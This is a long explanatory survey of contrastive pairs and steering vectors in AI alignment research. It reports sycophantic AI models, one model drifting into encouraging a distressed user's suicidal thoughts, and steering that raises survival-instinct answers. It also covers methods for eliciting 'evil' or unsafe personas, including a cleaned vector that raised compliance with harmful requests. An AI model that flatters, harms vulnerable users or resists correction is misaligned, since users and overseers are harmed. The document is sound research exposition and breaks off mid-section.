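# Pairs of opposite examples in AI alignment: steering, preference training and the persona a model is trained away from

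## What contrastive pairs are and what counts as an opposite

A contrastive pair is two examples that match as closely as possible, except that one shows a trait and the other shows its opposite or its absence. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use these pairs to detect a trait like honesty or flattery inside a language model, to turn the trait up or down, and to train a model toward one kind of answer and away from another. All of these uses need examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as a flattering or cruel reply, which a person or a model has to write. This raises the worry that the method also teaches the model the character its trainers want it to avoid. There is also a competing hope that a bad character is easier to recognise and suppress if the model represents it well.

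### Language models and the assistant persona

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these single predictions:

$$p(\text{text})=p(x_1)\cdot p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdot p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots$$

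Here $x_1$ is the first token, $x_2$ the second and so on, and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs the model on a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

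The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, writes two sentences about Bush's terms and stops. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers usually start with sample conversations, then use comparisons between better and worse answers, and add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The whole sequence is called post-training.

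Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people, and a base model learns to predict what each of them would write, so it can produce text in many characters, or personas. Post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted each of three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal state. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. Passing the same replies through the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, gave nearly the same pattern of differences, which suggests that the personas come from pretraining. The researchers also conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant persona. Over a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that persona and ended up encouraging suicidal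 thoughts. An unwanted persona may therefore exist in rough form before anyone writes a training example of it, and researchers disagree about how the examples change it.

The internal state in that experiment was a set of activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for every token. Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much of the work on pairs rests on the idea that a trait corresponds to a direction in this space, with points further along it corresponding to text that shows more of the trait. An earlier example of this idea is Word2vec, a 2013 system that represented single words as vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" led to a point near "queen". For character traits, the idea is an approximation, and sometimes a poor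 one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested it on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality and found that a single direction controlled some behaviours much less reliably than others. Braun argues that a straight line is too simple to match how the model represents those behaviours.

### Four replies to one weak story

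Suppose the trait of interest is flattery. A user pastes in a short story with a plot hole and wooden dialogue and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine.

| Reply | What it might contain | Relation to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "This is extraordinary. Send it today." | Shows the trait |
| Neutral reply | A remark that the story has four scenes, and a note on how magazines take submissions | No flattery, and no judgement of the work |
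| Honest criticism | "Not yet. The brother dies in scene two and speaks in scene four." | No flattery, and an accurate judgement |
| Cruelty | "This is embarrassing. You should give up writing." | No flattery, and more contempt than the work deserves |

Current models do flatter users in this way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that it had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to praise everything, including bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days (Lambert, *An Introduction to Character Training*). *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% of replies from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate was much higher where quality is a matter of interpretation. Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, compared with 0.3% of those on chemistry.

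Vennemeyer and colleagues get these figures by estimating how much praise a contribution deserves, given its quality and the person's expected ability, and counting only the praise above that level. Replies at or below that level score zero, so the neutral, honest and cruel replies all score the same. This is sensible for measuring flattery, but "less flattery" then describes three quite different characters, and a researcher who wants the opposite of flattery has to choose among them.

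The most modest choice of opposite is the absence of the trait. A reply can lack flattery because it passes no judgement at all, and researchers call such replies a neutral baseline. But a reply that is neutral on one trait may not be neutral on others. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained a comparison model to prefer neutral answers when users ask for personal advice. When users described harmful actions, the model explicitly endorsed or criticised the action in only 0.6% of replies, but it still soothed and validated users. When one user wrote about cheating on a girlfriend, the model replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating, which many readers would take as approval.

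At the opposite pole, a reply must actively express the contrary trait, and which trait that is depends on the dimension. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, list "candid" as the opposite of "sycophantic" and "good" as the opposite of "evil". *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise uses, as its anti-sycophancy control, an assistant that corrects errors plainly and holds its position under social pressure. If the dimension is candour, honest criticism of the story is the opposite of flattery, but if it is praise relative to merit, honest criticism is in the middle and cruelty is the opposite. A method that pushes a model "away from flattery" could therefore produce either honest criticism or cruelty, and only measuring both errors, flattery and undue harshness, will show which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured both. In quarrels where a crowd of readers had judged the user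 to be in the wrong, their training method cut the share of replies that sided with the user from 75.0% to 34.1%. On the same set of posts, the main model they trained also blamed blameless users more often. On a second set, which told each quarrel from both sides, they found no such shift toward criticism.

People can also easily pick the opposite of a neighbouring trait by mistake. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral question correctly, from sycophantic praise, where it compliments the user whether or not the claim is true. A model can tell a story's author that the plot fails and call the author a genius in the same reply, so a pair that contrasts agreement with disagreement would miss the sycophantic praise.

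A degraded answer can also pass for an opposite, though nobody intends it. If a method damages the model so much that its reply to the story wanders or contradicts itself, the reply will probably contain little flattery, and the method will look successful to anyone counting flattering sentences. Wu and Henriksson pushed the activations of three models toward and away from seven traits while the models answered school exam questions. In the smallest, Qwen3-4B, steering toward any of the seven opposites lowered the quality of the answers, and "factual" and "serious" were among the most damaging. Across their experiments, the failures included invented evidence, leaked planning notes and self-contradiction. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant effect, so the damage is not inevitable. Degraded answers can also be fluent. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a software toolkit for such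 interventions, show a model under a "happiness" setting that tries to console the owner of a dead dog and calls the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

### Why pairs, and what makes a good one

A researcher who wants to find flattery in a model's activations could average the activations from many flattering replies. The average would contain flattery, along with everything else the replies have in common, such as English prose, the subject of short stories and the layout of a chat. Subtracting the activations for honest replies to the same requests removes most of these shared features and leaves mainly the difference between flattery and honesty. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs that are almost identical. Both examples contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter,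 with one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The method averages over hundreds of pairs, because any single pair also has incidental differences. Preference training also compares two examples, a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, but uses the comparison to change the model's parameters.

The two examples in a good pair should differ a great deal in the target trait and very little in anything else.

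Failing the second demand can make steering much weaker, as an experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows. It compared directions computed from data with a natural mix of topics against directions computed from the same amount of data with about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. With one common method of computing the direction, the steering score fell from 0.565 on the natural mix to 0.306 on the skewed data. The resulting direction was very close to the direction for the topic itself (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), so the method had learned mostly the subject matter. Using topic labels to remove that component brought the score back to 0.583. The story example would have the same problem if all the flattering replies concerned fiction and all the honest ones concerned tax returns.

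The two halves of a pair match much more closely in some papers than in others. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matched for the same topic, similar length and similar syntax. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a looser pair for formality, which contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. Besides formality, these requests differ in genre, audience and probably length.

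The two demands conflict. Pairs that differ by one word have few unwanted differences, but "a chef is sad" contains very little of what a sad character would say or do. Freely written replies show far more of a persona but also have more unwanted differences. For instance, a flattering reply to the story tends to have more exclamation marks than an honest one. Researchers who use free text therefore add checks. Wu and Henriksson had a second model score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and kept it only if both scores reached 50. This removes replies that show the trait weakly or don't make sense. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a later check, on the set of test prompts, which is acceptable only if steering a behaviour changes that behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as it changes any other.

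### Four properties of an unwanted persona

Asking whether pairs make an unwanted persona "stronger" runs together several properties that need separate measurements. Take the persona of the flatterer.

Separability is how well one can tell from the activations alone that the flatterer is active. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on labelled activations and then score on examples it has not seen. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing gives 50%. High accuracy can mislead because activations may split by something other than the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues point out that their activations always split by answer letter, A or B, whatever the question is about, so they looked for a further split by behaviour and found it about a third of the way up the layers. Braun found that behaviours with a cleaner separation along the steering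 direction were also easier to steer reliably. Separability and ease of steering are linked but distinct, so there is reason to measure both.

Suppressibility is how far one can reduce a model's flattery and how much this damages its other behavior. The reduction alone means little, since a model that outputs nothing never flatters. Panickssery and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and saw no significant loss. However, they had already limited the strength of the intervention because stronger settings made the prose visibly worse. A knowledge test also doesn't measure unfair harshness, the most likely side effect of reducing flattery.

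Coherence is how fluent and realistic a persona's text is when the persona appears, and how consistently it behaves across situations. Human or model judges can score single replies for fluency. Consistency is harder to judge because it requires comparing replies across situations. For example, a model might flatter the author of a story but review the same person's code soberly, which would suggest more a habit than a persona. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example leads to many kinds of bad behaviour, is interesting largely because it seems to show this broader consistency.

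Elicitability is how little effort it takes to bring the persona out. Researchers commonly measure it by how often a prompt succeeds, how many fine-tuning examples are needed, or how hard they must push the activations along the trait's direction, which is set by a number called the steering coefficient. To measure prompt success, Lu and colleagues combined four system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) with five questions for each of 50 roles, and had a judge decide whether the model had taken on the role. In Lambert's account of steering along a direction for "evil", the model gives slightly less ethical advice at a coefficient of 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Such numbers do not carry over from one model to another. Wu and Henriksson used a coefficient of 2.0 throughout, and steering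 toward the traits changed answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and 0.021 in Qwen3-32B.

These properties can change independently. Training might make unprompted flattery rare even though a one-sentence instruction could still bring it out, or it might make the flatterer easier for a probe to detect without changing how often it appears. A fall in the rate of flattery after training is therefore evidence of suppression, but researchers have to try to bring the persona out to learn whether doing so has become harder.

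## How pairs of opposite examples become a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on the two examples in a contrastive pair, averaged over a set of pairs. When a researcher adds the vector to the activations while the model writes, the text shows more of the trait that the pairs contrast. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the researcher can apply the vector to one reply and leave it out of the next. Panickssery and colleagues computed each of their vectors in under five minutes on a single graphics processor.

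### The recipe

Suppose the trait is flattery. The researcher writes $N$ pairs, each consisting of one request with a flattering reply and the same request with an honest one. They run both texts through the model and save the activations from one layer at one token, often the last. If $h_i^{+}$ is the saved vector for the flattering text in pair $i$, and $h_i^{-}$ the one for the honest text, the steering vector is

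$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

Later, the model answers some new request. At the same layer, a short piece of code replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ should give more flattery, and a negative one should give less. The model then carries on as usual from the altered activations. The change persists because these models pass information upward through a running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its own result. Whatever the code adds at layer 13 is still in the total when the model picks the next token.

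A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the strongest effects around layer 13 of 32. When they added the layer 13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply from about layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information that the vector alters. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the search on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were roughly 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B, so the best layer in one model does not reliably predict the best layer in another.

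The same goes for the coefficient, because activations are much longer vectors in some layers and models than in others. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength,

$$\eta=\frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r}$$

where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the steering vector as applied and $r$ is the average length of the activations at that layer. At $\eta=0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

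### Three versions from 2023

The simplest version uses a single pair. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they called activation addition. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, padding the shorter one if needed to match the number of tokens, and subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The method also worked without an opposite prompt. In one of their main tests, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

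Panickssery and colleagues report that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours. Their own version, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of multiple-choice pairs, and they tested it on seven behaviours. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of answers that showed corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model, from 0.57 to 0.83. For answers that showed a survival instinct, the probability rose from 0.35 to 0.63. For sycophantic answers, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, although steering was meant to raise it. Steering did affect sycophancy in free text, where the steered 7B model told a user who proposed eating only dessert that this was a great idea.

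Vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, most strongly when added between layers 10 and 15. Directions for traits like these therefore exist before post-training, which fits the view that post-training selects among characters the model already learned in pretraining.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, wanted to read a model's internal state as well as change it. For a behaviour such as honesty, they gave the model one instruction that called for the behaviour and a reference instruction that did not, and collected the differences in activations. They then took the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences are largest overall. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a software toolkit that offers both methods, write it as

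$$w=\underset{\lVert w\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\lVert Xw\rVert^2$$

where each row of $X$ is the difference for one pair. The formula gives the same value for $w$ and $-w$, so the researcher still has to check which end of the line is the trait. Where labels are available, a trained probe can take the place of the principal component, according to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025).

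The average and the principal component are often similar, but they can differ. For example, activations might have only two numbers, one for flattery and one for length, and there might be only two pairs. The flattering reply is longer in one pair, giving a difference of (1, 3), and shorter in the other, giving (1, −3). The average is (1, 0), pure flattery, because the two length differences cancel. The first principal component is (0, 1), pure length, because length varies most. If the flattering reply is longer in both pairs, each difference is (1, 3), and both methods return a direction that is mostly length.

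### From a trait description to a persona vector

An answer letter shows very little of how a flatterer writes, and someone has to write hundreds of questions for each new trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a pipeline called persona vectors, in which language models write the material instead. Lambert describes it in his textbook, and several later papers reuse it with small changes. It runs as follows.

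1. The researcher supplies a trait and a short description, such as sycophancy, defined as excessive agreeableness and flattery.
2. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it, along with questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
3. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. A judge model scores the answers, and the researcher drops those that show the wrong behaviour or make no sense.
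5. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens of the answer. Call this average $a_i$.

The persona vector is the mean for the trait answers, $S^{+}$, minus the mean for the suppressed answers, $S^{-}$:

$$v=\frac{1}{|S^{+}|}\sum_{i\in S^{+}}a_i-\frac{1}{|S^{-}|}\sum_{j\in S^{-}}a_j$$

This is the same as averaging the difference pair by pair if the judge keeps every answer. If it rejects some, the two groups may no longer cover the same questions. For example, if the model refuses to play an evil character on the most dangerous questions, those questions would be missing from the evil group only, and the vector would then include some difference in subject matter.

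The data sets are small. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of system prompts and forty questions per trait, and kept half the questions for testing. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) built each vector from 200 answers.

The papers use different kinds of suppressing prompts. Wu and Henriksson asked for the opposite of the trait, so their "evil" vector runs from good to evil. Bas and Novak allowed the suppressing prompts to elicit either opposite or neutral behaviour. An "evil" vector could therefore start from active kindness in one paper and from ordinary helpfulness in another, so results for traits with the same name are not always comparable. Researchers also use the finished vectors to monitor traits and to intervene during training.

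### What steering can change, and at what cost

Feng and colleagues built vectors for the two poles of each dimension of the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality, and had a judge model score the trait in each answer from 0 to 100. A coefficient of 2 raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 and nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8. Dependability started at 93.5, so it had almost no room to rise. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this small increase to safety training. They may be right, but developers presumably train against carelessness too, and it was among the easiest traits to bring out. On a personality questionnaire they adapted for language models, most scores rose in nearly a straight line as the coefficient increased from −1 to 2.

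The linear relationship holds only up to a point. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and came close to zero at the highest coefficients. The fading makes sense, since incoherent text cannot show much of any trait. The two results are compatible if Feng and colleagues tested only coefficients on the rising side of the curve.

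Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model what to be. The scores, out of 100, are averages of how strongly the answers showed the target behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
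| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can shift a model's disposition but cannot give it facts. A vector can make a model more anxious, whereas playing Marie Curie requires knowledge of her life and work. This is plausible, but the ranking changes even within the paper. In the sweep over coefficients, character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, so the order seems to depend on how one picks the coefficient.

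Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with around 80. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include settings stronger than anyone would choose in practice. Even so, elicitability and coherence need separate scores, because steering brought out misaligned behaviour about as well as prompting did, but much of the text it produced was poor.

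Raj's experiment is a fairer test of careful use, because it limits how much capability a model can lose. It covered four models, the seven behaviours of Panickssery and colleagues and both directions of steering, 56 combinations in all. For each combination, Raj looked for the coefficient that changed behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss of capability, after an allowance for statistical error, under 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense. He then tested that coefficient on new questions without changing it.

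With a budget of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable setting. Of the other 24, only 9 still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions. With 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. Settings rarely failed because they no longer changed the behaviour. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 still changed it, and most failed on capability. Raj cautions that the strictest budget is hard to pass partly because the samples are finite, so 9 out of 24 probably overstates the damage.

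A budget protects only the abilities it measures. Under the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test used only 64 questions, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 individual cases, but the average drop is still well outside the budget. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also rose by 6.6% on ordinary text.

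The original evidence that steering barely affects a model's other abilities is worth re-examining for the same reason. Panickssery and colleagues tested general knowledge with two-option questions, where guessing scores 0.5. Their unsteered model scored 0.63. Most vectors barely changed that score, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57, nearly halving the model's margin over guessing.

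Short factual questions may also understate the effect of steering. In Wu and Henriksson's school exam experiment, steering shifted Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 0.070 on science questions and 0.261 on questions about reading and literature, on a scale from 0 to 1. A persona can affect an essay much more than an answer about cell membranes, and most conversations with an assistant are more like the essay.

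A vector that changes which multiple-choice option a model picks may not have captured the behaviour that the option describes. Raj took settings that worked on multiple-choice questions and had a judge model score free-form answers from 0 to 4. Steering toward sycophancy raised the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 2.77, but steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. The hallucination score rose by about the same amount whichever way the vector pointed.

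### What makes a vector unreliable

Raj tested whether the contrast matters, or whether any push of that size would change a model's answers, by comparing the real vectors with three kinds of control. The first was a random direction of the same length. The second was a random direction scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The third came from the same examples, but each pair was reversed with a probability of one half, so the positive half no longer consistently showed the trait. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answers by an average of 0.124 on new questions, while all three controls had an effect close to zero, so the effect depends on the consistent difference between the two halves.

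A vector that raises flattery on average can still be unreliable, with no effect or even the opposite effect on many individual prompts. Braun looked for warning signs in the pairs themselves and found that steering was more reliable when each pair's difference vector pointed close to the direction of the average. When the difference vectors pointed in many directions, the average represented few of the pairs well, and the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Researchers can check this before steering anything, because the check needs no generated text.

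Braun's other predictor is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Bas and Novak tested a related measure, the raw gap between positive and negative examples, and found no relationship with steering success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). The results seem to conflict, but Braun's index compares the gap with the spread within each group, and two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap heavily if both are widely scattered. Braun also studied a different model and used multiple-choice questions. The safest conclusion is that the length of a steering vector is not evidence that it will steer well.

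Bas and Novak found that about 10 examples were enough to find a workable direction, but that vectors from 100 or more could be applied at higher coefficients before the text became incoherent. Steering improved as they added examples, even though the raw gap between the two groups shrank. They advise researchers to collect more examples rather than more extreme ones. For unwanted personas, this means that nobody has to write the most extreme villain possible to get a usable vector.

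A vector may not capture the intended behaviour even if it comes from many pairs that agree with each other. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The directions were clearly distinct, yet they steered about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others. So different sets of pairs do not all recover a single "sycophancy direction". Each vector depends partly on the behaviour and partly on how the researcher posed the question.

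### What else the pairs put into the vector

A difference that runs the same way in every pair survives both the subtraction and the averaging, even if it is unrelated to the trait. In multiple-choice pairs, the obvious risk is the answer letter. If the sycophantic option were usually A, the vector would include a push toward the letter A and would score well on any test with the same layout. In free text, the risk is anything that tends to accompany the trait. Flattering replies may be longer and more excited than honest ones. They may also concern different subjects, which was the problem in the experiment with skewed topics in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

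Answer length can also affect the vector through the averaging. The persona-vector pipeline first averages within each answer, so long and short answers count equally. Some other methods pool the tokens from all answers, which gives a 400-token answer ten times the weight of a 40-token one. The contrasting system prompts are another risk, because the model writes every trait answer under an instruction to play a role. If the suppressing prompt asks only for ordinary help, the vector may represent role-playing in general as well as the trait.

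The first way to keep unrelated differences out of a steering vector is to use closely matched pairs, like the sentences in *Persona Non Grata*. Whole replies are much harder to match, so some researchers try to remove those differences from the vector afterwards.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a steering vector into components. They match each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in the negative texts and subtract, which gives thousands of small difference vectors. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference vector as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, in this case about four out of 16. To find out what each direction does, they steer a model with it and have a judge model describe how the text changes.

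One of their vectors contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones. In three of four combinations of model and layer, adding it did not make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. A possible reason is that the "unsafe" vector's components, as identified by the autoencoder, included directions for calling a request illegal or withholding the details. The researchers had selected the two sets of answers by how harmful they were rated. Text about harmful requests presumably also contains refusals, so the vector included refusal as well as harm.

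They then subtracted the refusal component $r$ from the vector, with both scaled to length 1:

$$v'=v-\langle v,r\rangle\,r$$

In the earlier of the two layers they tested in Qwen2.5 7B, useful compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the original vector and 0.352 with the cleaned one. In the earlier layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.014 with the original vector to 0.084 with the cleaned one. The changes in the later layers were small. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a vector can contain behaviour that its name excludes, but weaker evidence that removing a component works in general. It also means that if steering fails to bring out a bad persona, the cause may be a vector that mixes in other behaviour more than a robust model.

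An alternative is to build the vector from cleaner components, the features of sparse autoencoders. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) picks the features whose average activity differs most between texts that show a persona and texts that do not. A researcher can inspect the list and leave out a feature that tracks, say, exclamation marks. But the selection still depends on the same contrast, so if the two sets of texts also differ in some other way, features that track that difference will rank near the top unless someone notices and removes them.

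Even with cleaner vectors, a judge can mistake a side effect for the intended change. Siddique and colleagues used steering to reduce stereotypes in Mistral 7B's answers. On prompts about race, the average stereotype rating fell from 7.1 out of 10 to 2.2, compared with 5.0 when they just asked the model to be fair. In the example they print, however, the steered model avoids the stereotype by refusing to write the story. A refusal contains no stereotypes, so it gets a good rating even though it doesn't give the user a better story.

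The last approach trains the vector instead of computing it directly from the activations. *SYNC* (2026) compares the usual subtraction with BiPO, a method that freezes the model and adjusts only the steering vector. BiPO uses the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO), which normally adjusts a whole model so that it favours a chosen response over a rejected one. Here it adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the response with the persona more likely than its counterpart, and subtracting it does the reverse. This fits the vector to its effect on what the model writes, which is what a researcher cares about, but it requires a training run for each persona.

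This addresses one weakness of subtraction, which can pick up a difference in the activations that doesn't affect the output. The pairs still need to be matched, because any vector that makes the flattering reply more probable than the honest one will score well. If the flattering replies are always longer, that includes a vector that makes the model write longer replies.

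## Whether reversing a steering vector produces the opposite persona

If adding a steering vector makes a model more agreeable, subtracting it should make the model less agreeable. Many researchers go further and expect a disagreeable persona, so that one set of pairs would yield two personas. Whether they are right matters for safety, because subtracting a vector is a common way to suppress unwanted traits such as flattery or deception, and the subtraction also affects what the model does instead.

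### What a negative coefficient assumes

Let $n$ be the average activation for neutral text, $p$ the average for text that shows a trait, and $q$ the average for text that shows the opposite trait. The steering vector is $v=p-q$. Adding it to $n$ with a coefficient of $-\alpha$ gives $n-\alpha v$, which can equal $q$ only if $n$, $p$ and $q$ lie on one line. If $n$ also lies between $p$ and $q$, then $p-n$ and $q-n$ point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1.

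Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that neutral text is at (0, 0), flattery at (4, 1) and cruelty at (−2, 3). The cosine between the two poles is

$$\frac{4\cdot(-2)+1\cdot 3}{\sqrt{17}\cdot\sqrt{13}}\approx-0.34$$

The steering vector is (6, −2), and subtracting half of it from neutral gives (−3, 1), which is 2.2 units from cruelty. Changing the coefficient hardly helps, since the closest any coefficient gets to cruelty is (−2.7, 0.9), still about 2.2 units away. Neutral itself is only 3.6 units from cruelty.

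A little algebra identifies what is missing:

$$q-\left(n-\tfrac{1}{2}v\right)=\frac{p+q}{2}-n$$

The right-hand side is the midpoint of the two poles minus neutral, here (1, 2). It represents what flattery and cruelty share and neutral text lacks. For example, both pass a strong judgement on the writer, while a remark that the story has four scenes does not. Subtracting one pole from the other to create the vector cancels this shared part, so no coefficient can restore it. Adding the vector has the same problem, since a step of plus one half gives (3, −1), which misses flattery by the same (1, 2).

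The result is worse if the pairs contrast flattery with neutral text, because the vector then contains no information about cruelty. The vector is (4, 1), and subtracting it gives (−4, −1), which is 4.5 units from cruelty, farther than neutral was.

A reversed steering vector may miss the opposite persona's point in activation space and still produce that persona's text. Later layers may respond to only some of the directions, so (−3, 1) could still produce cruel text if the second number barely affected the output. Testing whether reversal works therefore requires checking what the model writes.

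### Reversing a sentiment vector

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, ran such a test on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. They steered it with a vector for positive minus negative sentiment, then with the same vector reversed, and compared both with their own method, which keeps the two poles together.

Their measure, the win ratio, is the share of prompts for which a classifier scores the steered reply higher on the target sentiment than the unsteered one. A win means a more positive reply for a positive prompt and a more negative reply for a negative prompt.

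| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vector | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Reversed vector | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor, which keeps both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The reversed vector made replies to negative prompts more negative at least as often as the standard vector made replies to positive prompts more positive, so reversal does shift sentiment in the opposite direction. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present this as a weakness because each vector favours one side, and they wanted to strengthen whatever sentiment a prompt already had. The result would still suit a researcher who wants a negative persona.

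However, the win ratio measures only how often replies move in the right direction, not how far, so a slightly flatter reply counts as much as a despairing one. It also doesn't show whether the reversed vector puts the model in the state it is in when it writes negative text naturally, and the two-dimensional example gives reason to doubt that it does.

The conceptor is a matrix that replaces the single direction. It multiplies each direction $j$ in the activations by

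$$\gamma_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+a^{-2}}$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly the example texts are active along that direction, and $a$ sets how selective the matrix is. Directions that matter in the examples pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones shrink toward zero. Because the examples come from both poles, the matrix has no preferred end. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe its performance as balanced, but 0.48 on negative prompts is roughly what one would expect if steering changed replies at random.

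Their political experiment gives better evidence that opposite poles share something. The model was told it was a Republican, then answered multiple-choice questions with one left-leaning option, one right-leaning option and two neutral ones. The conceptor raised the share of left-leaning answers from 50.3% to 54.0% and right-leaning answers from 44.0% to 46.0%, while the neutral answers disappeared. These changes are small, but a left-minus-right vector cannot be expected to increase both, because the subtraction cancels whatever partisan text on both sides has in common.

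### Low poles from a flipped sign

Personality research offers a larger test, because each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) has a recognised low end. Feng and colleagues built a separate vector for each pole. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built one direction per trait from 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples and reached the low pole by flipping the sign. To check the sign, they steered the model slightly in each direction and examined its replies to a few labelled prompts.

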